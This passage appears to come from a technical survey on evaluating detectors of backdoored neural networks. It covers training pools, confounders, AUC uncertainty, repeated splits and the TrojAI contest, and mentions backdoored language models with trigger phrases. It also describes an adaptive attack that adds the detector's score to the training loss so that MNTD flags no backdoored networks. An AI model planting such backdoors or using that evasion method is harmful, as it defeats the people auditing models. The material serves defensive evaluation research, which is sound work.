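The method also needs networks that train quickly. Each digit classifier took about 12 seconds to train, so all 4,096 took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Even 128 networks of each kind gave good results, but the CIFAR-10 target networks were only 61% accurate, far less than a customer would expect from a commercial network.

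### Smaller pools, larger pools and quality filters

Larger networks take longer to train, so researchers who use them often have smaller pools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained 85 clean and 85 backdoored networks across three datasets and three architectures. They used 40 of each kind for CIFAR-10, 30 for German traffic signs and 15 for a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each architecture on ImageNet, they compared only five clean networks with five backdoored ones, so the overall AUC of 0.99 or higher gives little information about any one architecture.

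The backdoors in this pool were also strong and fairly uniform. The triggers were dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks in various colours and positions, the poisoning rate was 10% to 12%, and every backdoored network had an ASR of at least 98.6%. (With a weaker backdoor, at an average ASR of 30%, the AUC fell to 0.82.)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried an automatic threshold, which flags a network when the score for one class is far from the scores for its other classes. With it, their detector caught 74 of the 85 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 18 clean ones. Youden's J was 0.66, down from 0.95 with the hand-picked threshold. The automatic threshold could be applied to a single new network, so 0.66 is closer to what a buyer could expect.

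*Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) trained a much larger pool of 3,460 networks, about half of them clean, on three sets of small images. It used 47 trigger patterns, as well as colour filters that change the whole image. Some backdoors sent all triggered images to one label, some gave each class a different wrong label, and some mixed the two. The researchers placed the triggers at random positions because a network might otherwise learn the position and ignore the pattern.

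The researchers set the poisoning rate at 15% to 20% after finding that rates around 50% made networks classify ordinary images poorly, while rates below 10% weakened the backdoor. They also rejected any backdoored network whose accuracy was not close to that of the clean ones, giving a difference of 2% as an example. These choices exclude attacks that a customer would notice or that would not work, so detection rates on the pool apply only to well-made backdoors.

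TrojAI's evaluators worked on an even larger scale, producing 19,264 networks in 27 datasets, roughly half of them backdoored. The tasks included classifying images, detecting malware and steering a simulated vehicle, and the largest networks were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the early image rounds, the evaluators pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later they introduced triggers that worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour.

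For some of these backdoors, the evaluators had to make sure the network learned the intended rule. A network might learn that a red polygon means "speed limit", whatever the sign. They therefore also put the polygon on other classes of sign and left those labels correct, which forced the network to use the polygon and the sign together.

The programme also had 28,235 leftover networks, more than it used. NIST released these separately, warning that they might be badly trained (*Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, 2025). Some had missed the required accuracy or ASR, but others were extras, so the total can't be used to calculate a failure rate. More than half came from a March 2021 round on classifying the sentiment of text, which used 2,664 networks and left 15,464 unused.

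Checking accuracy and ASR does not catch every flaw in a pool. In one language-model round, TrojAI's evaluators used fixed phrases as triggers, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrases were repeated so often in training that a backdoored model would complete this one after seeing only the word "mercury". This made the backdoors very easy to find, and the evaluators had to change how they inserted them. A detector that looked for such completions would have scored well in that round by relying on a flaw that a more careful attacker could avoid.

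### Confounders

A detector can score well by picking up any consistent difference between the clean and backdoored networks. A difference that comes from how the researchers trained the networks, and not from the backdoor, is a confounder. Accuracy is the most obvious one. Suppose that every clean network in a pool classifies 93.0% to 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and every backdoored one 92.0% to 92.6%. All of them would pass a filter that allows a gap of two percentage points, but ranking them by accuracy alone would give an AUC of 1.

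Clean and backdoored networks in real pools can differ in accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the least accurate clean network scored 92.6% and the least accurate backdoored one 90.5%. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Xu and colleagues, clean target networks averaged 61.3%, compared with 61.2% for networks with small triggers and 59.5% for those with overlays. These figures do not show that either detector relied on accuracy. A simple way to check would be to use accuracy as a detector score and report its AUC alongside the real detector's.

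TrojAI's evaluators tried to keep ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples from passing as backdoors. They limited each image network to four triggers, partly because more triggers could cause mistakes on ordinary images. In the third round, as Edraki and colleagues note, the evaluators used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with the correct labels. This made it more likely that a patch with a strong effect was a planted trigger. False positives still occurred, and teams had to build filters to remove them.

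The training recipe can be a confounder too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector for small language models based on how far fine-tuning has moved their weights. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the detector flagged them as backdoored. After the weight changes were rescaled to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six clean models in that run, down from two, and still caught every backdoored one. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, but the test revealed a fault that would not have shown up in a pool trained at a single learning rate.

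For the same reason, a pool should vary the training settings equally for clean and backdoored networks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report random learning rates and batch sizes for their clean networks, but list only the attack settings for their backdoored ones. If the training settings did differ between the two groups, some of DistScan's success could come from that difference.

Seeds and starting weights matter most for detectors that take the weights as input. Suppose a team trains each clean network from different random weights, but trains all the backdoored ones from a single clean network. The backdoored networks would then have similar weights, and a detector could learn to identify them by their shared origin. Splitting the pool at random into training and test sets would not reveal the problem, because both sets would contain networks trained from that clean network.

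The main advantage of training one's own pool is that researchers can rule out confounders by training two networks from each seed, with the same data and settings, and poisoning the data for only one of them. Any consistent difference between the two groups must then come from the poisoning. Nobody can do this with networks downloaded from strangers. However, the difference may not be useful for detecting backdoors. If poisoning always lowers accuracy by one point, for example, a buyer without matching clean networks could not use that drop to tell whether a network was poisoned.

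### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Researchers can train each network from scratch, starting with random weights, or fine-tune an existing network by training it further. Edraki and colleagues argue that every network in a pool should be trained from scratch to avoid bias. TrojAI's evaluators trained networks from scratch where they could, but this was too expensive for large language models. They used existing networks for those and for object detection.

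Weight analysis is much easier on fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so networks from the same source stay similar, and a given weight tends to have the same function in all of them. A detector can subtract the source network's weights and analyze only the changes. A pool of fine-tuned networks is realistic for one type of attack, in which someone downloads a public network, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. It is less realistic when the buyer doesn't know the source or when the seller trained the network from scratch.

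Networks trained from scratch lack this common layout. A simple network with one hidden layer calculates

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ φ(wₖ · x)

where each k is a hidden unit, wₖ holds its incoming weights, vₖ is its outgoing weight, and φ is a fixed function. A sum is the same in any order, so renumbering the units changes the position of every weight without changing the network's behaviour. Even ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Training from random weights can end in any of these arrangements, so the weight at a given position in one network has no particular relation to the weight at that position in another.

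Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting each layer's weights from smallest to largest before fitting their linear classifier. If one network's weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, and another's are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, both lists become −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Each position then has the same meaning in every network, such as "the hundredth-smallest weight in this layer". Sorting loses the information about which units each weight connects, and that information is useful if the networks already share a layout.

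They compared the two versions on networks from a 2022 contest, which were trained from scratch, and on fine-tuned networks from a TrojAI image round. The AUCs for the contest networks are averages over repeated random splits.

| Starting weights | Architecture and dataset | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
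| Random | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Without sorting, the classifier performed close to chance on two of the four sets of networks trained from scratch. Sorting raised the AUC to at least 0.87 on all four. On the fine-tuned networks, sorting made the classifier worse, most of all for the ResNets. The size of this effect is uncertain because the classifier reached 0.99 both with and without sorting on the hidden test networks of the same TrojAI round.

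The CIFAR-100 row doesn't fit the explanation. Those networks also started from random weights, yet the unsorted classifier separated them perfectly. Huster and colleagues do not say why. The backdoor may have had an effect that survives any reordering, or the two groups may have differed in some other way. The AUC cannot be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

The researchers trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using two architectures and two triggers. The backdoors worked essentially every time. For each architecture, clean and backdoored networks had the same average accuracy to the nearest percentage point, so average accuracy was unlikely to reveal which networks were backdoored. This makes the evidence from this pool cleaner. With sorting, 20 labelled networks were enough to reach an AUC above 0.95 for both architectures,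 while the version without sorting did very poorly.

The choice of starting weights can also affect which family of detectors appears best. TrojAI's evaluators found that weight analysis suited fine-tuned networks, while trigger inversion worked better on networks trained from scratch.

### Attacks outside the pool

A pool contains only attacks that its builders thought of. Random draws vary the details of those attacks but cannot produce a new kind. If a detector catches 95% of the backdoored networks in a pool, that is evidence only of how well it detects attacks within the ranges the researchers drew from.

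Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on attacks that its shadow networks did not include to find out how much this matters, and it still performed well. With larger triggers in the shape of an apple, a heart or a watermark, the AUC was at least 0.97 on digits and 0.89 on CIFAR-10. It was at least 0.98 for all-to-all attacks, although every backdoored shadow network had a single target label. It was at least 0.92 for two attacks that do not poison the training data in the usual way, one of which first appeared after they had proposed MNTD.

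Backdoored networks were harder to detect when their architecture was missing from the shadow networks. The researchers tested this on networks that tell cats from dogs, each time leaving one of six architectures out of the shadow networks and using it for the target networks. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, but there were only 16 clean and 16 backdoored target networks for each architecture.

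None of these attackers was trying to avoid MNTD. Xu and colleagues next considered one who knows the whole detector, including its parameters and its ten test inputs. Such an attacker can add the detector's score to the quantity that training minimises:

minimise L_train + λ · L_mal

L_train is the usual training loss, which covers ordinary accuracy and the backdoor. L_mal is the score MNTD would give the network, and λ sets the weight of L_mal. With λ = 1, MNTD detected none of the backdoored networks, and they lost almost no accuracy or ASR. MNTD had an average AUC of 0.97 against attackers who did not try to evade it.

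They then changed the detector so that it draws the meta-classifier's parameters at random for each test and adjusts only the test inputs. An attacker can still practise against a random meta-classifier, but not against the one the defender will use. Against attackers who did this, the AUC averaged 0.89 over the nine combinations of task and attack, with a low of 0.76. This is a large improvement, but it was measured against only one evasion strategy, which the detector's designers chose.

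Berta and colleagues addressed evasion by including networks backdoored by evasive attacks in the reference pool. In their most varied test, the consumer-protection authority's reference pool had 90 clean and 90 backdoored networks, and 50 of the backdoored networks came from attacks designed to evade detection. A separate test pool, representing the training company, had 25 networks of each kind. The larger reference pool also let them try a rival meta-classifier, but they acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to it. That method assumes that the triggers in the test networks also appear in the training pool, which was not true in this experiment.

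## Repeated random sampling and the uncertainty of a result

A detector's AUC on one pool is an estimate. If another team trained a new pool by the same recipe and ran the same detector on it, they would get a somewhat different AUC. To judge whether a detector with an AUC of 0.93 is better than one with an AUC of 0.90, a reader needs to know how large such chance differences usually are.

### Four sources of variation

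The result can change for four reasons, and each calls for a different kind of repetition.

| What varies | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks are in the test set | Draw new test networks, or resample the scores of the old ones | The fitted detector |
| Which networks the detector learned from | Draw new training networks and refit the detector | The test networks |
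| The detector's own random choices | Run the detector again with a different seed | All the networks |
| The seeds of the networks | Train new networks with new seeds | The data, the attack and the training settings |

The second row applies only to detectors that learn from labelled networks. The first and last rows overlap in practice because a newly trained network usually has a new trigger and target label as well as a new seed.

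Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) are among the few to report how much a detector's own randomness changes its results, in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*. Their detector pastes randomly coloured squares of several sizes onto clean images and counts how often the network confidently gives a wrong answer. They report that using different random colours changed the AUC by 0.02, which they call "very small".

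On 288 networks from TrojAI's third round, their detector had an AUC of 0.903, and an older one called ABS had 0.910. A new set of random colours could produce a gap more than twice as large. They preferred their own detector because its cross-entropy was lower, 0.318 against 0.355, but the 95% margins they report are about 0.075 and 0.072. Each detector's result lies well within the other's margin, so these figures are weak evidence that either one is better.

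### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited supply of similar networks would give. Hanley and McNeil published an approximate formula for the standard error of an AUC. For an AUC of A, measured on m backdoored and n clean networks, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) / mn] × [1 + (m − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n − 1)A/(1 + A)]

If the mn pairs of networks were independent, the first bracket alone would be the variance of the AUC. The second bracket corrects for each network appearing in many pairs. With an AUC of 0.90 and 50 networks of each kind, the first bracket is 0.09/2,500 = 0.000036 and the second is 1 + 4.5 + 23.2 = 28.7. Their product is 0.00103, so the standard error is its square root, 0.032. Treating the 2,500 pairs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.006.

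An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

| Networks of each kind | Standard error at AUC 0.90 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.71 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

With six networks of each kind, about the size of the first Neural Cleanse test, the calculated upper limit is 1.09, which is impossible, so the table cuts it off at 1. Using ten times as many networks reduces the standard error by a factor of only about three.

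The same formula can give the number of networks a pool needs. For medical prediction models, a common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without, and *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) recommends a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. For an expected AUC of 0.90, that width requires 79 networks of each kind. Many pools are smaller. The lowest AUC in DistScan's main test, 0.91 on 18 backdoored and 18 clean networks, has a standard error of about 0.05.

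The formula doesn't work when a detector separates the two groups perfectly. If A is 1, the standard error is 0 however few networks there are, but a perfect result on 18 networks of each kind doesn't guarantee a perfect result on the next 18. When A is 1, it is better to calculate separate confidence limits for the TPR and FPR.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. It treats the pool as a stand-in for the wider population of networks and draws new pools from it:

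1. Score every test network once and store the scores.
2. Draw m backdoored networks from the m in the pool, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Draw n clean networks in the same way.
3. Calculate the AUC of the drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the AUCs as a 95% interval.

Detector A in the earlier example had an AUC of 0.875, with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the backdoored networks and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for the clean ones. One draw might contain backdoored scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and clean scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Twelve of the 16 pairs in this draw are in the right order, so its AUC is 0.75.

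The detector runs only once per network, so the bootstrap adds little computation even for a slow trigger inversion method. It also works for statistics that lack a simple formula, such as partial AUC. The evaluator must draw whole networks, because resampling the images that a detector runs through each network would measure a different and usually much smaller uncertainty. If several networks come from one parent, the evaluator should draw them all together.

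The bootstrap measures only the first source of uncertainty in the table, because the detector and its scores stay fixed. It also fails when the detector separates clean and backdoored networks perfectly, because every draw then has an AUC of 1 and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

### Two detectors on the same pool

When two detectors score the same networks, part of the luck is shared. A pool with many weak backdoors lowers both AUCs. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) showed radiologists how to use this correlation to get a smaller standard error for the difference between two areas. The usual method today is DeLong's test, published in 1988. As Grolleau and colleagues write it, the test statistic is

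Z = (A₁ − A₂) / √(Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 Cov)

Var₁ and Var₂ are the squared standard errors of the two AUCs, and Cov is their covariance, which is usually positive. If the detectors are equally good, a Z beyond ±1.96 occurs about 5% of the time.

To estimate these quantities, DeLong's method gives each network a placement value, as *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) sets out in an appendix. For a backdoored network, it is the share of clean networks that score lower. For a clean network, it is the share of backdoored networks that score higher. Ties count half. Detector B in the same example gave the backdoored networks 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the clean ones 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so the placement values are:

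| | Placement values, backdoored | Placement values, clean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Detector B | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.875 |

The mean of either list is the AUC. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the backdoored values divided by m, plus the variance of the clean values divided by n. For Detector A, this is 0.0208/4 + 0.0625/4 = 0.0208, so the standard error is 0.14. Detector B has the same variance. Matching the two detectors' lists network by network gives a covariance of 0.0104 between their AUCs, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0208 + 0.0208 − 0.0208) = 0.14. If the two detectors had been tested on separate sets of networks, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.20.

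Sharing a pool can therefore save a lot of training. Suppose two detectors have true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95, and a team wants an 80% chance of finding the difference statistically significant. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 125 clean and 125 backdoored networks. With a separate pool for each detector, it would need about 240 of each in every pool.

Very small differences in AUC are hard to establish even with DeLong's test. On the 288 networks that Zhang and colleagues used, half of them backdoored, an AUC near 0.90 has a standard error of 0.019. Their detector's AUC differs from that of ABS by 0.008, which would be significant only if the correlation between the two AUCs were about 0.98 or higher. The test also treats the two detectors as fixed, so it leaves out the further variation from new random colours.

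### How many clean networks a low false positive rate needs

Papers often report that a detector raised no false alarms. What this implies depends on the number of clean networks. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms in n clean networks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest FPR still reasonably compatible with a spotless record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 clean networks, p is 0.058, so a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of clean networks would produce no false alarms in one such test out of 20. For n clean networks, p is approximately 3/n.

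| Clean networks, none flagged | FPR could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single false alarm among 50 clean networks raises the limit from 5.8% to 9.1%. To support the FPR of 0.09% needed in the earlier screening example, a detector would have to produce no false alarms on about 3,300 clean networks, more than almost any published pool contains.

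These limits hold only if the researchers fixed the threshold before scoring the clean networks. A threshold placed just above the highest clean score gives no false alarms on those networks, whatever the detector's true FPR. Running the detector on more images, or repeating the experiment on the same clean networks, doesn't improve the limits.

### Repeated random splits

The standard error, the bootstrap and DeLong's test all take a fitted detector as given. If the detector learns from labelled networks, the evaluator also needs to know how much the result depends on which networks it learned from. Repeated random sampling covers both the training and the test networks by splitting the pool many times:

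1. Choose the number of trials R, the share of networks to hold out and all of the detector's settings.
2. Draw that share of the backdoored networks at random, and the same share of the clean ones. These are the test set.
3. Fit the detector on the remaining networks. Choose any threshold from these networks too.
4. Score each test network once and calculate the AUC.
5. Return all the networks to the pool and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are R results.
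6. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst results, and give an error bar that allows for the overlap between trials.

Drawing separately from each class, as in step 2, is called stratified sampling. It matters most for small test sets. If an evaluator drew four networks from a pool of 20 clean and 20 backdoored ones without regard to class, all four would belong to the same class about 11% of the time, leaving the AUC undefined. Stratified sampling also keeps the base rate constant, so scores that depend on it, such as precision, vary less between samples.

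Researchers have to make every choice that uses labels inside the loop, after each split. If they select the thousand most informative weights using the whole pool and then split it, the test networks have influenced the detector.

Huster and colleagues used random splits for two purposes. The first was to tune their linear weight classifier for the TrojAI networks. Its only adjustable setting is the strength of regularisation, which limits how closely it can fit the training networks. They tried values from 0.0001 to 10,000. For each value, they made 30 random splits with 10% of the training networks held out, and they kept the value with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out networks. They then refitted the classifier on all the training networks and submitted it to TrojAI's server, which scored it on hidden networks. The published AUCs come from these hidden networks, not from the 30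 splits.

For the 2022 contest networks, by contrast, the reported result came from the random splits, because the organisers had published labels only for the 250 training networks in each task. To avoid tuning on the test networks, Huster and colleagues fixed the regularisation setting at 3, a value that had worked well in other experiments.

### Why trials from one pool are not independent

The 30 trials reuse the same networks, so dividing the standard deviation of their AUCs by √30 does not give the correct standard error, as it would if each trial used new networks. With 10% held out, any two training sets have about 90% of their networks in common, and each test network has a one in ten chance of appearing in any other trial's test set. If the pool happens to contain unusually easy backdoors, all 30 AUCs will be higher.

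Dietterich, in a 1998 review of tests for comparing learning algorithms, found that a t-test on several random splits often reports a difference where there is none, and advised researchers never to use it. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Suppose each trial's result has variance σ² and any two trials have a correlation of ρ. Then the variance of the mean of R trials is

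σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/R]

More trials shrink the second term but not the first, so the error never falls below σ√ρ. The observed variance between trials, S², is misleading as well. Its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ), because luck that all the trials share doesn't show up as differences between them. Expressed in terms of S², the variance of the mean is

S² × [1/R + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

The correlation is hard to estimate from the data. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the pool held out for testing, which turns the last term into a simple ratio:

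corrected variance = S² × (1/R + n_test/n_train)

For 30 splits with 10% held out, the bracket is 1/30 + 1/9 = 0.144, compared with 0.033 for the naive calculation. The corrected error bar is therefore √(0.144/0.033) ≈ 2.1 times as long as the naive one. With 1,000 splits it would be nearly 11 times as long, because the naive error bar keeps shrinking as splits are added while the real uncertainty barely changes.

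If each trial tests 25 networks from a pool of 250, a standard deviation of 0.06 between trials would be typical for an AUC near 0.90. After 30 trials, the naive error bar would be 0.011 and the corrected one 0.023. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.020 for a fixed detector that scores all 250 networks once. The corrected figure is more plausible because the naive one would imply that 30 trials on overlapping parts of the pool give more information about the detector than the whole pool does.

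Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by simulation. They drew 500 small datasets from a standard letter-recognition collection and tested two standard learning methods on each, mostly with 15 splits. They set the tests to give a false result 10% of the time. They called the uncorrected test's error rate "ridiculously high", but the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below it when 10% of the data was held out. Using more than 15 splits hardly improved the corrected test's ability to find real differences.

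The correction is approximate for detectors. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for a mean loss, where each test example contributes a separate error. An AUC depends on pairs of networks, but placement values show that it behaves much like an average over networks, so the correction should be about right unless the test sets are very small. The derivation also assumes that the loss on a test example depends on how many training examples there are, but not on which ones. A detector that changes a lot when a few training networks change would need a longer error bar.

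### A thousand subsamples in TrojAI

The final report of TrojAI has an example of how narrow an interval from resampling can become. Reese and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to combine the programme's detectors. They tested whether a forest using five detectors from the third round was as good as one using all 17. On all the networks kept for this test, the cross-entropy was 0.149 with five detectors and 0.148 with 17.

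They then repeated the comparison 1,000 times. In each trial, they fitted both forests on a random 75% of one set of networks and tested them on a random 75% of another. Both forests used the same subsamples, so the comparison was paired. The 95% interval for the mean difference was 0.0004 to 0.0014 in favour of the forest that used all 17 detectors.

This interval is short mainly because there were 1,000 trials. Its width implies that the difference in a single trial typically varied by about 0.008, and running 4,000 trials would have halved the width without adding any networks. Any two subsamples shared about three-quarters of their networks. The interval therefore shows that the average difference over subsamples of these networks is slightly below zero, but it doesn't show how the two forests would compare on new networks. Reese and colleagues sensibly conclude that there may be little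 practical difference between them.

The spread of the trials was more useful than the interval. In the sixth round, the forest using all seven eligible detectors had a slightly better average than one using four. But 1.2% of the seven-detector forest's trials had a cross-entropy above 0.4, and the worst reached 0.499, while the four-detector forest never exceeded 0.327. Averages alone would not show why a user who gets only one forest might prefer the one with four detectors.

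### The mystery-shopping experiments

Berta and colleagues used several kinds of repetition in their study of a consumer-protection authority that orders a network from a training company. They studied semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a whole category of unrelated images instead of a pattern added to an image. For instance, one network learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". To build each backdoored network, they chose a class at random and added images from a random outside category to that class's training examples.

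Most of their pools had only 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks, so they used leave-one-out testing. They set one network aside, chose the threshold from the other 27, and classified the one they had set aside. Repeating this for every network gave 28 classifications, from which they calculated one value of Youden's J. On CIFAR-10, their method reached a J of 0.86 for ordinary networks and 1.00 for networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

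They then asked how likely guessing was to produce such results. If each verdict were a coin toss, the number of correct verdicts would follow a binomial distribution. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, J is twice the share of correct verdicts, minus 1.

| Correct verdicts out of 28 | J | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing | Lower 95% limit for J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.29 | 0.092 | −0.06 |
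| 19 | 0.36 | 0.044 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.0000015 | 0.58 |
| 28 | 1.00 | 0.000000004 | 0.80 |

A detector must get at least 19 of the 28 verdicts right to pass the usual 5% test. K-Arm, a trigger inversion method used for comparison, got exactly 19 right on the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Passing the test shows little, because with 19 correct verdicts the lower limit for J is barely above zero. Even a detector that gets all 28 right could have a true J of 0.80.

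The p-values need caution because the binomial test assumes independent verdicts, but the 28 thresholds come from almost identical sets of networks. Berta and colleagues also tried 100 versions of their method on each of four pools, combining five sets of test images, five measures of distance and four ways of summarising the distances. If all 100 versions were no better than chance, we would expect about four to get 19 or more verdicts right. Trying that many versions could therefore produce a J near 0.36 by chance, but could not plausibly produce a J of 1.00.

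Berta and colleagues also measured the effect of the reference pool, the networks from which the authority sets its threshold. They trained 36 more clean and 36 more backdoored networks on Imagenette, a ten-class selection of photographs, for a total of 50 of each kind. They set aside 10 of each as a fixed test set. From the remaining 80, they drew 500 random reference pools of each size, from 2 to 40 networks of each kind. They calculated J on the test set for each pool and averaged the 500 values for each size.

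Enlarging the reference pool helped when it was very small, but beyond that the best versions of the method gained little. This suggests that an authority would need to train only a few dozen networks. Every pool was evaluated on the same test networks, so differences between pool sizes can't be due to one size having an easier test.

The height of the curve is less certain than its shape. With 10 test networks of each kind, a detector that is right 90% of the time has a J of 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.13, and averaging over 500 reference pools does not reduce that error. The randomly drawn pools also overlap more as they grow. At 40 networks of each kind, only one pool is possible, so the variation between pools is zero whatever the detector.

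They did a similar comparison on their more varied collection, which included backdoors designed to evade detection. The best version of the method had an average J of 0.68 across 500 random reference pools of 28 networks each, and a J of 0.72 with all 180 reference networks. A version that compared the networks on ordinary test images improved more, from 0.39 to 0.48. On these networks, the choice of images affected J much more than a sixfold increase in pool size.

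### Repeats with newly trained networks

Resampling an existing pool cannot replace training new networks, which takes longer but adds real observations. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, repeated their whole experiment ten times, dividing the training data differently each time. They considered a company that regularly updates its own network and wants to know whether the latest update planted a backdoor. Their detector, MIST, compares the distribution of values inside the network before and after the update. It raises an alarm if the change is much larger than the changes seen in 15 practice updates on clean data.

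The ten repeats gave 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks for each of 32 combinations of dataset and attack. MIST classified 95% of the networks correctly on average, compared with 75% for FeatuRE, the best of three earlier detectors. Pasini and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the two detectors' counts of correct and incorrect classifications. The test calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise if both detectors were equally accurate. The difference was significant in 11 of the 32 combinations.

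MIST may still have been better in the other 21, even though the difference there was not significant. With only 20 networks, the test can detect only large differences. If one detector makes no mistakes, the other has to make at least five before the p-value falls below 0.05. On CIFAR-10 networks with a faint blended trigger, for example, MIST scored 100% and FeatuRE 80%, and the difference was not significant.

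Fisher's test also doesn't quite fit, because it treats the two detectors' verdicts as if they were about different networks. McNemar's test suits paired verdicts better, as it uses only the networks on which the detectors disagree. For one attack on CIFAR-10 that uses reflections as triggers, MIST made no mistakes and FeatuRE made five. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.047, and the exact McNemar test gives 0.063. For another attack on the same dataset, McNemar's test gives the lower p-value, 0.016 against 0.041 for Fisher's.

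Pasini and colleagues combine all 32 comparisons and report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴, which overstates the evidence. Within each dataset, the counts for clean networks are identical for all eight attacks, which suggests that the paper reused the same ten clean networks each time. MIST's 320 verdicts without a false alarm would then cover only 40 clean networks, and its FPR could still be as high as 7%. FeatuRE wrongly flagged six of the 40. Counting each clean network once gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference in false alarms. MIST's advantage in catching backdoors is much clearer, since it found 286 of 320 backdoored networks while FeatuRE found 202 of 315.

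Ten networks of each kind are also too few to rank the attacks. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, MIST's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 depending on the attack. An AUC of 0.75 on a group of this size has a standard error of 0.11, so much of the ordering of the attacks in the middle of that range could be due to chance.

### Attacks missing from the pool

All of these error bars describe variation among networks like those in the pool. If no network in the pool contains a certain kind of backdoor, none of the resampled pools will either, no matter how many bootstrap draws are taken. If a detector catches 95% of 250 backdoored networks, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. But if 30% of the backdoors that a buyer encounters are of a new kind that the detector always misses, its TPR in use will be about 0.67.

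Training more networks by the same recipe would not help either. It would narrow the interval around 0.95, which is correct for the attacks in the pool but not for this buyer. Berta and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study. They could test only some of the open-ended range of image categories that an attacker can use as triggers. They also designed the evasive attack themselves and cannot rule out that someone else will find a better one.

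## Public contests with hidden test networks

Berta and colleagues designed both their detector and the attack meant to evade it. In a public contest, the organisers train the networks and keep the labels hidden, while outside teams build the detectors. The designers of DistScan picked their threshold after seeing the labels, which a contest team cannot do.

Much of this evidence comes from two contests. TrojAI ran for several years and covered many tasks. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran from July to November 2022, and its tasks also included building backdoored networks that detectors would miss.

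### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. It hired several teams from universities and companies to build detectors. NIST ran the tests and a public leaderboard, which other researchers could also enter. The programme ran in rounds, most of them devoted to a single task, such as classifying images or answering questions. For each detection round, NIST normally divided the networks into three sets:

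| Set | What the teams could see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The networks and their labels | Building and tuning detectors |
| Test | Only their own detector's scores | Ranking teams on the leaderboard |
| Holdout | Nothing during the round | Checking whether teams had adapted to the test set |

As Reese and colleagues describe it, a submission went through four steps:

1. The team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any computer, and uploaded it.
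2. NIST's server, which looked for new files about every ten minutes, copied the container to an isolated virtual machine with no network connection.
3. The detector examined each test network and returned a probability that it was backdoored.
4. The server compared these probabilities with the labels and posted the results on the leaderboard. The team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.

Reese and colleagues rejected the alternative of sending teams the unlabelled test networks and asking for predictions, because people could then step in whenever the software failed, or study the networks by hand to work out how the backdoors behaved. The programme's goal was detectors that worked without such help. The drawback was that research code had to run unattended on somebody else's machine, so NIST provided a separate server with a few public networks where teams could check for crashes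 first.

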